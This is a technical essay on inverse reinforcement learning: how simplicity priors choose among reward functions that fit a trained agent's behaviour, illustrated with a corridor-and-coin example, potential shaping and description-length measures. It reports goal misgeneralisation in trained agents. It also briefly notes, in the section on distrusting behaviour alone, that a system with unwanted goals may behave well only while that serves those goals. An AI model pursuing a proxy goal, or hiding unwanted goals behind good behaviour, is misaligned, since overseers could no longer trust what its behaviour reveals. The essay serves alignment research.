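# Simplicity priors for choosing among reward functions that fit a trained agent's behaviour

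## One policy, many rewards: what a simplicity prior is asked to settle

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The reward function assigns a number to each state the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches what an agent does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Usually a great many would. A simplicity prior is one way of choosing among them. Before looking at the behaviour, the observer gives more weight to reward functions with short or sparse descriptions, and so favours the simpler of two that explain the behaviour equally well.

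*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces two research traditions, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Here the subject is a trained agent, typically a neural network. Two reward functions can both fit everything the agent did in training but predict different behaviour later, so the choice between them has practical consequences. A simplicity prior always selects one, but it is harder to tell whether the simplest reward that fits is the one the network acts on.

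### Definitions

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action.

A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function, $R(s, a)$, gives the number the agent earns for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The value of a policy is the discounted total that an agent following it can expect:

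$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

A policy $\pi^*$ is optimal if $V^{\pi^*}(s) \geq V^{\pi}(s)$ for every state $s$ and every rival policy $\pi$.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is known and the goal is to find a policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the data for the inverse problem as a log of states, actions and next states. The problem is inverse because the log omits the rewards. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called the main obstacle "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. They addressed it by choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible.

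Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical problem holds too little information to justify a single answer. In their small example, an agent keeps returning to a state from which chance may carry it to either of two others. Perhaps the reward lies in the state it returns to, or perhaps in one of the two it sometimes reaches from there. They proposed a probability distribution over rewards instead, which takes three ingredients. The prior $P(R)$ is the weight the observer gives reward $R$ before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood $P(O \mid R)$ is the probability of the observed behaviour $O$ if $R$ were the agent's reward. The posterior $P(R \mid O)$ is the weight $R$ deserves afterwards, and Bayes' theorem supplies it:

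$$P(R \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(O)}$$

Call two candidate rewards, or reward hypotheses, tied when they give the observed behaviour the same probability. Dividing one posterior by the other then cancels everything except the priors:

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid O)}{P(R_2 \mid O)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

When reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, only the prior can favour one over another, and more observations of the same kind would not change that. This is a good reason to examine closely where the prior came from.

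### A corridor with a coin

The running example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 1 and can move one cell left or right. In training, a coin always lies in cell 5. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it succeeds and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. After training, it always goes right.

One reward hypothesis, "reach the coin", gives 1 for the move that first enters the coin's cell. Another, "reach the end cell", gives 1 for the move that first enters cell 5. The coin is always in cell 5 during training, so the two functions assign the same reward to every move the agent could have made in training. Going right from cell 1, the agent reaches cell 5 on its fourth move, for a discounted reward of $0.9^3 = 0.729$ under either hypothesis. Any detour would delay the reward, so going right is optimal under both.

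In a different layout, the agent starts in cell 3 and the coin lies in cell 2. The table gives the value of each first move, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

| First move from cell 3 | "Reach the coin" | "Reach the end cell" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.729 |
| Right | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The hypotheses now recommend opposite moves.

CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles towards a coin, is a real example of this. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) defines the rival rewards much as above, with 1 for first getting the coin and 1 for first reaching the right of the level. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation,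 the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

The problem in the coin example can also arise in other tasks. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well, but they could lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red.

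### Summary, prediction, representation

Suppose an analyst reports that the simplest reward consistent with the corridor agent's behaviour is "reach the end cell". The analyst could mean this as a convenient summary of what the agent did, as a prediction that the agent will go right from cell 3, or as a claim that the network internally represents the end cell as a target and uses that representation to choose its actions. These readings are easy to confuse, and evidence that supports one may give no support to another.

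Using a reward to summarise behaviour requires only a record of that behaviour and an agreed way of measuring length. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a notion of roughly this strength, counting behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well. Several goals can meet this standard at once, and none needs a counterpart inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has a reward function in this sense: 1 if it does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. A reward like that fits any behaviour, but it is generally as long as a full description of the behaviour, so a penalty on length helps by favouring rewards that compress the record. In the corridor, though, "always go right" is already about as short as either reward hypothesis, so the reward adds almost nothing as a summary.

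Reward functions are worth inferring mostly because they help predict behaviour in new environments. A policy learned in one environment may be useless in another, but Ramachandran and Amir note that one can compute a new policy from a reward function when the environment changes. Economists rely on the same property. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied. Researchers could not tell directly from past purchases what a tax cut would do, so they estimated what car buyers wanted and simulated their choices under other tax rates.

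That works only if the estimate picks out the right reward among those that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, observe that rewards which fit the same demonstrations may produce different policies in a new setting, so choosing among them requires a rule. Their rule takes a kind of average over a bounded set of the rewards that fit. Simplicity is an alternative rule, and the demonstrations don't support either one. Observing the agent in a situation where the hypotheses disagree, such as cell 3, could provide evidence for a prediction.

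Knowing the right reward may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study agents whose utility the observer knows but whose internal model of the world is hidden. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It has learned their effects perfectly in the population it was trained on, but must now treat patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two world models fit all the original data exactly. Under one, the first treatment scores 0.8 on average for the new patients and the second 0.2. Under the other, the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.8. The observer therefore cannot tell which treatment the system will choose, despite knowing what it is maximising. The same problem arises in the corridor, where an agent with the coin reward would also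 go right from cell 3 if its internal model placed the coin at the right-hand end whatever the layout.

An agent with no goal, only a fixed habit of moving right, would behave the same way. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a standard way psychologists distinguish goals from habits in animals. The experimenter moves the water in a maze. If a rat stops running to the old location after minimal training, they count that as evidence for a goal representation; if it keeps going there, habit is the more likely explanation. Moving the coin tests the agent in the same way. Turning left for the coin is good evidence against the habit, but going right is consistent with both "reach the end cell" and "always go right".

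The observer has to look inside the system to settle questions about representation. Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system searches for actions that score well on some internal objective depends on its internal structure, not its inputs and outputs. They therefore distinguish the behavioural objective, which perfect IRL would recover, from the objective the system uses in its own search, if it runs one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds two reasons for distrusting behaviour alone. An agent may fail at a goal because it lacks the skill, and a system with unwanted goals may behave well for as long as doing so serves them.

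Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give an example of internal evidence in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. At one layer, they found that the activity of eleven of the 128 channels (grids of numbers that the network computes from the image) tracked the cheese. Raising a single number in one of those grids often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. They also replaced the activity of all eleven channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at a fork in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

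This causal evidence is much stronger than a correlation, but it shows only that the network encodes a target's location, which falls well short of a reward function written in the weights. Moving the real cheese also redirected the agent more reliably than any of the edits did, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. With the same network, the agent headed for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the agent that chooses moves and the part that estimates their value had settled on different stand-ins for the coin. There may therefore be no single reward function to find inside a network.

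### What an observer of a network can check

Most IRL theory developed around people and other experts whose internal workings the observer cannot see. An economist, for example, sees people's choices but only part of the information behind them. Someone studying a trained network can usually observe much more, at least if they have the developer's access.

The training reward is on record, which makes "reach the coin" a candidate but not the leading one. The corridor's designer wrote code that rewards reaching the coin, but the learning algorithm received only a stream of numbers, and code that rewarded reaching cell 5 would have produced the same stream. Knowing the training reward does allow checks that nobody could run on a person. For instance, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes training a model afresh on the inferred reward and comparing the result with a run on the true one.

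The observer can also use the agent's training history. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses this history to predict what agents will pursue in new environments. With access to the weights, the observer can intervene on the network's internals, as Mini and colleagues did. The observer can also build new situations and restart the agent in each one as often as necessary, without the agent remembering earlier attempts. Arghal and colleagues note that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone, provided that the agent sees everything relevant, maximises its utility perfectly and keeps the same goal in every new environment. They doubt that agents built on language models meet those conditions.

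This kind of access also makes the prior testable. An economist's prior over what a stranger might want mostly expresses the economist's own ignorance, but a network comes from a training procedure that someone can rerun. Shah and colleagues observe that when several solutions perform well in training, which one emerges depends on the learning method's inductive biases (whatever makes it prefer one such solution over another) and on chance, such as the random starting values of the network's weights. One could train the corridor agent a thousand times from different starting values, place each copy in cell 3, and count how many go left. A simplicity prior that puts most of its weight on "reach the end cell" implies a prediction about that count, which the experiment could show to be wrong.

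## Sorting the ties: which differences between rewards matter

A prior is needed only when the evidence does not distinguish between rewards, so the first step is to list the rewards that fit and find out how they differ. Some differences could never affect the agent's behaviour, while others have not affected it only because training never created a situation in which they would.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons an observer may be unable to tell rewards apart. The first, "representational unidentifiability", applies to rewards that are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. No experiment can distinguish such rewards. The second, "experimental unidentifiability",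 applies to rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any where the observer has watched the agent.

### Units, constants and the reward of zero

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes only the units. Amin and Singh prove that, for rewards attached to states in tasks that never end, this rescaling and adding a constant are the only changes that preserve the optimal policies in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states give the same optimal policies as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the original rewards minus 1, divided by 3.

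That result assumes an agent that always picks the best action. Many models instead use the Boltzmann choice rule, under which an agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, such an agent picks it 73% of the time. Doubling all the rewards raises this to 88%. An observer can therefore infer the scale of the rewards from how consistently the agent chooses, unless the observer also has to guess how random the agent is.

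Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step can change which policy is optimal if the agent can end the episode. In a task that never ends, the constant adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. But if the corridor episode ends when the agent enters cell 5, the agent controls how many times it receives $c$. Going straight to cell 5 is worth $0.729 + 3.439c$, while staying away for ever is worth $10c$, so an optimal agent avoids cell 5 once $c$ exceeds 1/9. A negative $c$ leaves its route unchanged, but if the corridor had a trapdoor that ended the episode early, the agent might take it to avoid further penalties.

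The reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule it out if the observer asks only whether the behaviour is optimal. A simplicity prior would then favour it, since hardly any reward has a shorter description. Using a likelihood solves the problem. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent with zero reward would go left half the time, so four moves right in a row would have a probability of 1/16, and ten such runs would have a probability below one in a trillion. Although the behaviour is optimal under the zero reward, that reward does not predict it, so it is not tied with a reward that does.

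### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change a reward without changing behaviour. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add the discounted potential of the next state to each reward and subtract the potential of the current one:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any route, these additions cancel in pairs, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every policy. If the episode can end, the final state must have a potential of zero, or the total would depend on when the agent got there.

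We can check this on the corridor by starting with "reach the end cell" and using the optimal value of each cell as its potential. Cell 5, where the episode ends, has a potential of zero. A move left from cell 1 leaves the agent against the wall.

| Cell | Potential | Right, original | Right, shaped | Left, original | Left, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0729 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1539 |
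| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |

Going straight to cell 5 has a discounted return of 0.729 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped reward. Suppose the agent instead takes a detour, going right, then left, then right four times. It reaches cell 5 on the sixth move, so its return under the original reward is $0.9^5 = 0.5905$. Under the shaped reward, the only non-zero reward on the detour is −0.1539 on the second move, which is −0.1385 after discounting. The detour's return is therefore 0.1385 lower than the direct route's under both rewards.

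The shaped reward has nothing special at the end cell. It penalises moving left, which is roughly the reward one would write for an agent with a habit of going right. So a reward that describes a goal and one that describes a habit can be the same up to shaping, and behaviour under the training dynamics cannot distinguish them. Rawat and Rust give an extreme version, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly because it just restates the policy.

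The original and shaped rewards call for different behaviour when the dynamics change. Suppose someone swaps the controls in cell 1, so that "left" moves the agent to cell 2 and "right" leaves it against the wall. Under the original reward, the agent should press "left" once and then "right" three times. Under the shaped reward in the table, pressing "left" in cell 1 still gives −0.0729 and pressing "right" still gives 0, so the agent should press "right" for ever and stay against the wall.

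The prediction fails because the observer stored the shaping term as a fixed number for each state and action. If the observer recalculates it from the agent's moves, the term subtracts 0.0729 each time the agent stays against the wall and nothing when it moves to cell 2, so the prediction is correct again. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Ng and colleagues (1999) with the general result that shaping defined on transitions preserves the optimal policies whatever the dynamics. The discount factor in the shaping term must still match the agent's.

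Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An agent trained by a method whose reward absorbs the training dynamics failed completely. The agent developed a new crawling gait when it used a reward from a second method, which was designed to separate the reward from a shaping term.

### Situations that training never produced

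Behaviour also reveals little about rewards in places the agent avoids. An optimal corridor agent never moves left from cell 2, so the reward for that move could be any value up to about 0.15, even −100, without changing what the agent does. Above that, the agent would earn more by shuttling between cells 1 and 2 than by going to the end.

Rewards are unconstrained in states that training could not produce. In the corridor, the state includes the positions of both the agent and the coin, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end cell" disagree only in states that never occur in training.

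### What behaviour can identify

The sharpest results concern entropy-regularised agents. These maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, where entropy is the measure of randomness and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Write $V(s)$ for the optimal value of a state with the bonus included. The best policy then follows a Boltzmann rule:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)V(s') - V(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

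Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)V(s')$$

With enough data, an observer who knows the dynamics, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ can work out everything on the right except $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that $V$ could be any function of the state. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, each choice of $V$ gives exactly one reward that explains the policy. Any two of these rewards differ by a shaping term whose potential is the difference between their value functions, so shaping is the only ambiguity left once the observer knows the whole policy.

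Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The corridor has four cells where the agent chooses between two moves, so a reward consists of eight numbers. The policy gives one independent probability per cell, which leaves four numbers undetermined. These are the potentials of the four cells.

Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economists' models of choice over time. In those models, people's choices look random because the observer cannot see everything that influences them, but the choice probabilities have the same form. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a similar limit in a special case where the change in an agent's behaviour is exactly a Bayesian update. In that case, one can infer relative incentives within a context from behaviour, but not the context's baseline reward.

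Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theorem from finite to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks of fixed length. They also show that if the observer knows the policy at every state, including states that never occur, the reward is determined up to shaping. If the observer knows only the distribution of the agent's trajectories, the reward can also change arbitrarily on events of zero probability. These are the events that the starting states and the dynamics rule out, such as finding the coin in cell 2. They are the same for every entropy-regularised agent in a given environment, because each such agent gives some probability to every available action.

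That second case matters for neural networks because an observer can feed the network an image of the corridor with the coin in cell 2 and read the action probabilities. The theorem then applies only if the network still acts well according to a single reward in these unfamiliar states.

An agent that always takes the same action in a given state reveals less about its reward. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, such a policy shows which action is best but not by how much. The observer gets inequalities instead of the equation above, and many more rewards satisfy them.

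### Evidence and assumptions that shrink the set

A reward and its shaped version may give the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Cao and colleagues show that if two agents share a reward but face sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, their policies together determine that reward up to a constant. Near-identical environments work poorly in practice because small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

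Changing the discount factor helps distinguish a shaped reward from the original because shaping adds bonuses and later deductions that cancel at one discount factor but not at another. In the corridor, the difference would appear in the action probabilities, since a perfectly optimal agent would go right under either reward, even with a discount factor of 0.5.

Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. For rewards that depend only on the state, each optimal policy the observer sees imposes a set of linear inequalities, and the reward must satisfy all of them. If the observer can choose any dynamics, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments removes all the experimental ambiguity. If the observer must pick from a fixed set of environments, repeatedly choosing the most informative one comes close to the best possible selection.

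These guarantees assume that the agent behaves optimally in each new environment, which is a strong assumption for a trained network with fixed weights. If it pushes against the wall after the controls change, its reward may penalise the "left" command, or it may not have learned that the controls changed (an ambiguity about its planning). Retraining it in the new environment would remove the second explanation but might also change its goal.

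The observer can also narrow the set by assumption, for example by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. Most policies fit no reward of this kind, so the data can contradict the assumption. When such a reward exists and the dynamics are deterministic, Cao and colleagues show that behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are directly linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, and they are linked if a chain of direct links connects them.

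In a five-cell corridor task that never ends, all the cells are linked if the agent can stand still against the walls. If the walls bounce it back instead, every step takes it from an odd-numbered cell to an even one or the reverse. Adding 0.9 to the reward of every odd cell and subtracting 1 from that of every even cell then leaves its behaviour unchanged, because the changes cancel after discounting. Whether the reward can be recovered therefore depends on how the walls work.

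Economists often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang calls fixing these rewards a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions, even when the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

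The corridor shows how both can be right. Setting the reward for every left move to zero recovers "reach the end cell", while setting the reward for every right move to zero produces the fines for going left. The two rewards fit the behaviour in training equally well, but they give opposite predictions when the controls in cell 1 change. An analyst who had not noticed the choice might report a goal in one case and a habit in the other.

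### A sorting rule

The observer should first decide which situations the attribution has to cover, because a difference between rewards that is harmless in one range of environments may matter in another. The usual ties then sort as follows.

| Difference between two rewards | When behaviour could reveal it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rescaling | Never, for an exactly optimal agent | Choose a scale |
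| The same constant at every step | When the agent can affect the length of the episode | Choose a constant if it cannot; otherwise test |
| Shaping recalculated from actual moves | Never, if the discount factor stays the same | Choose one version |
| Shaping stored for each state and action | When the dynamics change | Change the dynamics |
| Rewards in situations absent from training | When those situations arise | Create them |

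If a difference between rewards can never affect behaviour in the chosen range, a convention is enough to choose between them, but the choice is not a finding about the agent. Amin and Singh rescale every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one reward from the set.

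If more observation would settle a tie, the observer should run the experiment, as long as it is safe and affordable. For example, moving the coin to cell 2 would distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end cell" better than arguing about which is simpler. Sometimes the tie doesn't need settling, because every reward in the surviving set gives the same prediction. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that this is true of certain predictions, so it is worth checking whether the one the observer needs is among them.

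A simplicity prior is for the remaining differences, which matter in the chosen range but which the observer cannot test before having to rely on the answer. Suppose the coin moves to cell 2 and the agent, starting in cell 3, still goes right. Both "reach the end cell" and "reach the end cell, unless the corridor has more than fifty cells" fit this behaviour. A longer corridor would test that exception, but no finite series of tests could rule out every exception of this kind.

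An observer has to fix the conventions before measuring simplicity, because equivalent rewards can differ greatly in length. "Reach the end cell" needs one non-zero number in the table above, while its shaped version needs four. An observer who measured whichever version an algorithm returned could penalise a simple goal just because that version was long.

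## Choosing a measure of simplicity, and reasons to trust it

Once the conventions are fixed, the observer still has to decide what counts as short. Practitioners use several measures, and in the corridor example they lead to different conclusions about whether the agent has a goal or a habit, and about which goal it has.

### Adding up the rewards, or counting them

The oldest measure in IRL adds up the sizes of the rewards. For a reward with one number per state, this sum is the L1 norm, $\|R\|_1 = \sum_s |R(s)|$. Ng and Russell included it in their first algorithm, which Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate in full. Let $m_s(R)$ be the margin in state $s$, meaning what the agent would lose by taking the best alternative action once and then returning to its observed policy. Up to a constant factor, the problem is to

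$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_s m_s(R) - \lambda \|R\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_s(R) \geq 0 \ \text{ and } \ |R(s)| \leq R_{\max}$$

The first constraint makes the observed policy optimal, and the second stops the rewards from growing without limit. $\lambda$ sets the penalty on each unit of reward. As it rises, more entries fall to zero, and at a critical value they all do. Zhu and colleagues derive that value and recommend setting $\lambda$ just below it, which gives what they call the "simplest" reward. They tested the method on a 16-by-16 grid with $\lambda = 2$. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (1 would mean the same pattern, and a random reward would score about 0), and its optimal policy chose the right action in 94% of the cells.

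An alternative measure counts the non-zero rewards and ignores their size. The two measures can give different results, as they do for the two versions of "reach the end cell" from the shaping example.

| Reward | Non-zero entries | Sum of absolute values | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for entering cell 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.588 |
| Fines for moving left | 4 | 0.588 | 0.588 |

Shaping leaves every margin unchanged, but a measure that counts nonzero rewards favours the goal, while one that adds up their sizes favours the fines. If we run Ng and Russell's program on the corridor's eight move rewards, the critical value of $\lambda$ is 1. Just below that value, the program puts the largest fine allowed on every left move and gives nothing for moving right, so the result in effect describes the agent's habit of not moving left.

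If the task instead never ends, the agent can stand against the walls, and rewards attach to cells, the same program puts a single reward on cell 5 and zero everywhere else for any $\lambda$ between 1.8 and about 6.2. The agent now collects that reward at every step it spends in cell 5, so one reward is enough to produce large margins in all five cells. The finding that "the sparsest reward is a goal" may therefore result from how the analyst modelled the end of the episode.

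Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the wide margins and the sparseness as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution. Their own method minimises $\|R\|_1$ while requiring every margin to be at least 1. Applied to the corridor's move rewards, it also returns the habit, with a penalty of 1 for each left move. The L1 norm also helps bound how much data the method needs when the observer has to estimate the environment's dynamics. With enough data, the inferred reward makes the observed policy optimal, which is a useful guarantee but is also true of every other reward in the tied set.

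Ramachandran and Amir give the penalty a Bayesian reading. Suppose the reward in each state is an independent draw from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|r|/b}$. Then

$$-\log P(R) = \frac{\|R\|_1}{b} + \text{constant}$$

so finding the most probable reward means trading fit against the L1 norm, with $1/b$ as the price. Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the policy is optimal and fully specified. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that another of Ng and Russell's algorithms, which works from sampled trajectories, corresponds to a uniform prior. A citation of Ng and Russell therefore doesn't tell a reader whether an attribution used a simplicity prior at all.

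Ramachandran and Amir justify the Laplace prior by observing that in many real tasks most states have negligible rewards, which one could check by surveying tasks. The prior is also less sparse than its reputation suggests, because a draw from a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero. Exact zeros appear in the single most probable reward function, but generally not in an average over the posterior.

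Neither counting the rewards nor adding them up can distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end cell". The agent and the coin can each be in any of five cells, which makes 25 pairs of positions. "Reach the coin" rewards the five pairs in which the positions match, and "reach the end cell" rewards the five in which the agent is in cell 5, so the counts and the sums are equal.

An analyst could instead write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = \sum_i w_i \phi_i(s)$, and count the non-zero weights. If the features include "the agent is in cell 5" but only give the coin's position, a reward for reaching the end cell needs one feature and a reward for reaching the coin needs several. Adding the feature "the agent is touching the coin" means each reward needs only one. So whoever chooses the features determines, before seeing any behaviour, whether one reward counts as simpler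 than the other.

### Measuring length in bits

The most general measure is the length of a program that computes the reward. For a programming language $U$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $R$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program:

$$K_U(R) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = R\}$$

A prior based on program length gives a reward function whose program is $L$ bits long a weight of $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a prior of this kind over all computable reward functions and call the result "Universal IRL". Such a prior can't be computed exactly, because no algorithm can in general compute Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program). In practice, people use the shortest program they can find, or a smaller language they can search.

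Any prior can be read as a code and any code as a prior, since a hypothesis with probability $P$ corresponds to a description of $-\log_2 P$ bits. This is the basis of the minimum description length principle, which Rissanen introduced in 1978 and which Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, survey. In its simplest form, the principle selects the hypothesis with the smallest total of

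$$-\log_2 P(R) - \log_2 P(O \mid R)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the reward, and the second is the number needed to state the behaviour once the reward is known. For tied rewards, only the first term differs.

Smaller languages make the search practical. In *Language Inference for Reward Learning*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe tasks with regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. They write each demonstration as a string of events. For example, WISG means that the agent collected wood and iron, went to the crafting station and picked up a gem. The expression (WI|II)SGG* matches strings in which the agent makes a tool from wood and iron or from two irons, then collects at least one gem. Each symbol and operator adds a penalty, and an expression with total penalty $c$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-c}$. In the experiments,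 they kept only the lowest-penalty expression that accepted all the successful demonstrations and rejected all the failures.

They gave the method between 6 and 14 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, then tested whether it could pick out the successful trajectories in new layouts. On most tasks it did better than neural networks trained on the same demonstrations. This is a success for a simplicity rule in unfamiliar situations, but the researchers had written the ten goals as regular expressions, so the right answers were already short in the chosen language. The method also beat the networks on Overcooked, a cooking game, which is better evidence because the researchers had not written its objective as a regular expression.

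Roboticists often describe a task in temporal logic as a set of clauses such as "always avoid the edge", "eventually place the plate" and "place the plate before the bowl". *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) sets priors over formulas built from these three kinds of clause. In a test of laying a dinner table, the inferred formula was up to 90% similar to the true one. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) treats a task more abstractly, as a set of acceptable trajectories, and puts a prior over a chosen class of such sets. Leaving a task out of the class has the same effect as giving it an infinite description length.

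In this work on logical formulas, the likelihood favours longer formulas over shorter ones when a demonstration satisfies both. As *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) explains, a formula with $N$ clauses has $2^N$ combinations of true and false clauses. If all are equally likely by default, a demonstration has a one in $2^N$ chance of satisfying the formula, so one that does is stronger evidence for a formula with more clauses. Every training run in the corridor satisfies "reach the coin and reach the end cell", so this likelihood would favour the conjunction over either half. This reasoning is sensible when a teacher chooses demonstrations to convey a task, but it has much less force for a trained agent, which isn't trying to convey anything.

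Program length ignores computing time, and a very short program may take longer to run than any agent could wait. One remedy, due to Levin, adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length, so that doubling the running time adds one bit. Orseau and colleagues discuss a relative of this measure called the speed prior. They ask whether a system is better described as an agent, which optimises a reward, or as a device, which maps inputs to outputs. If devices are penalised for computing time but agents are not penalised for planning, almost everything looks like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest changing the weight of a reward from $2^{-L}$ to $2^{-2L}$.

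That correction also shifts the odds between two goals, even though the goals haven't changed. If describing the end cell takes 4 bits and describing the coin takes 6, doubling the exponent raises the odds in favour of the end cell from 4:1 to 16:1. The planner's length raises harder problems, which depend on how well the agent plans.

### The corridor in two languages

In a language built around positions, which has a short word for the last cell but has to describe a coin by its shape and colour, the end cell takes 4 bits and the coin takes 6. The prior weights are therefore $2^{-4} = 1/16$ for the end cell and $2^{-6} = 1/64$ for the coin. Both goals fit the behaviour equally well, so the posterior odds are the same as the prior odds, 4 to 1. If these are the only candidates, the analyst is 80% confident that the agent wants the end cell.

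A second language, built around objects, has a short word for coins but can only describe the end cell as the one with a wall on its right. "Reach the coin" now takes 4 bits and "reach the end cell" takes 6, so the analyst reverses the earlier conclusion and is 80% confident that the agent's reward is for reaching the coin. Neither language is strange, and no description has changed in length by more than 2 bits.

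The standard reply to this worry is the invariance theorem. Call a language universal if one can write any computable function in it. For any two universal languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every object $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c$$

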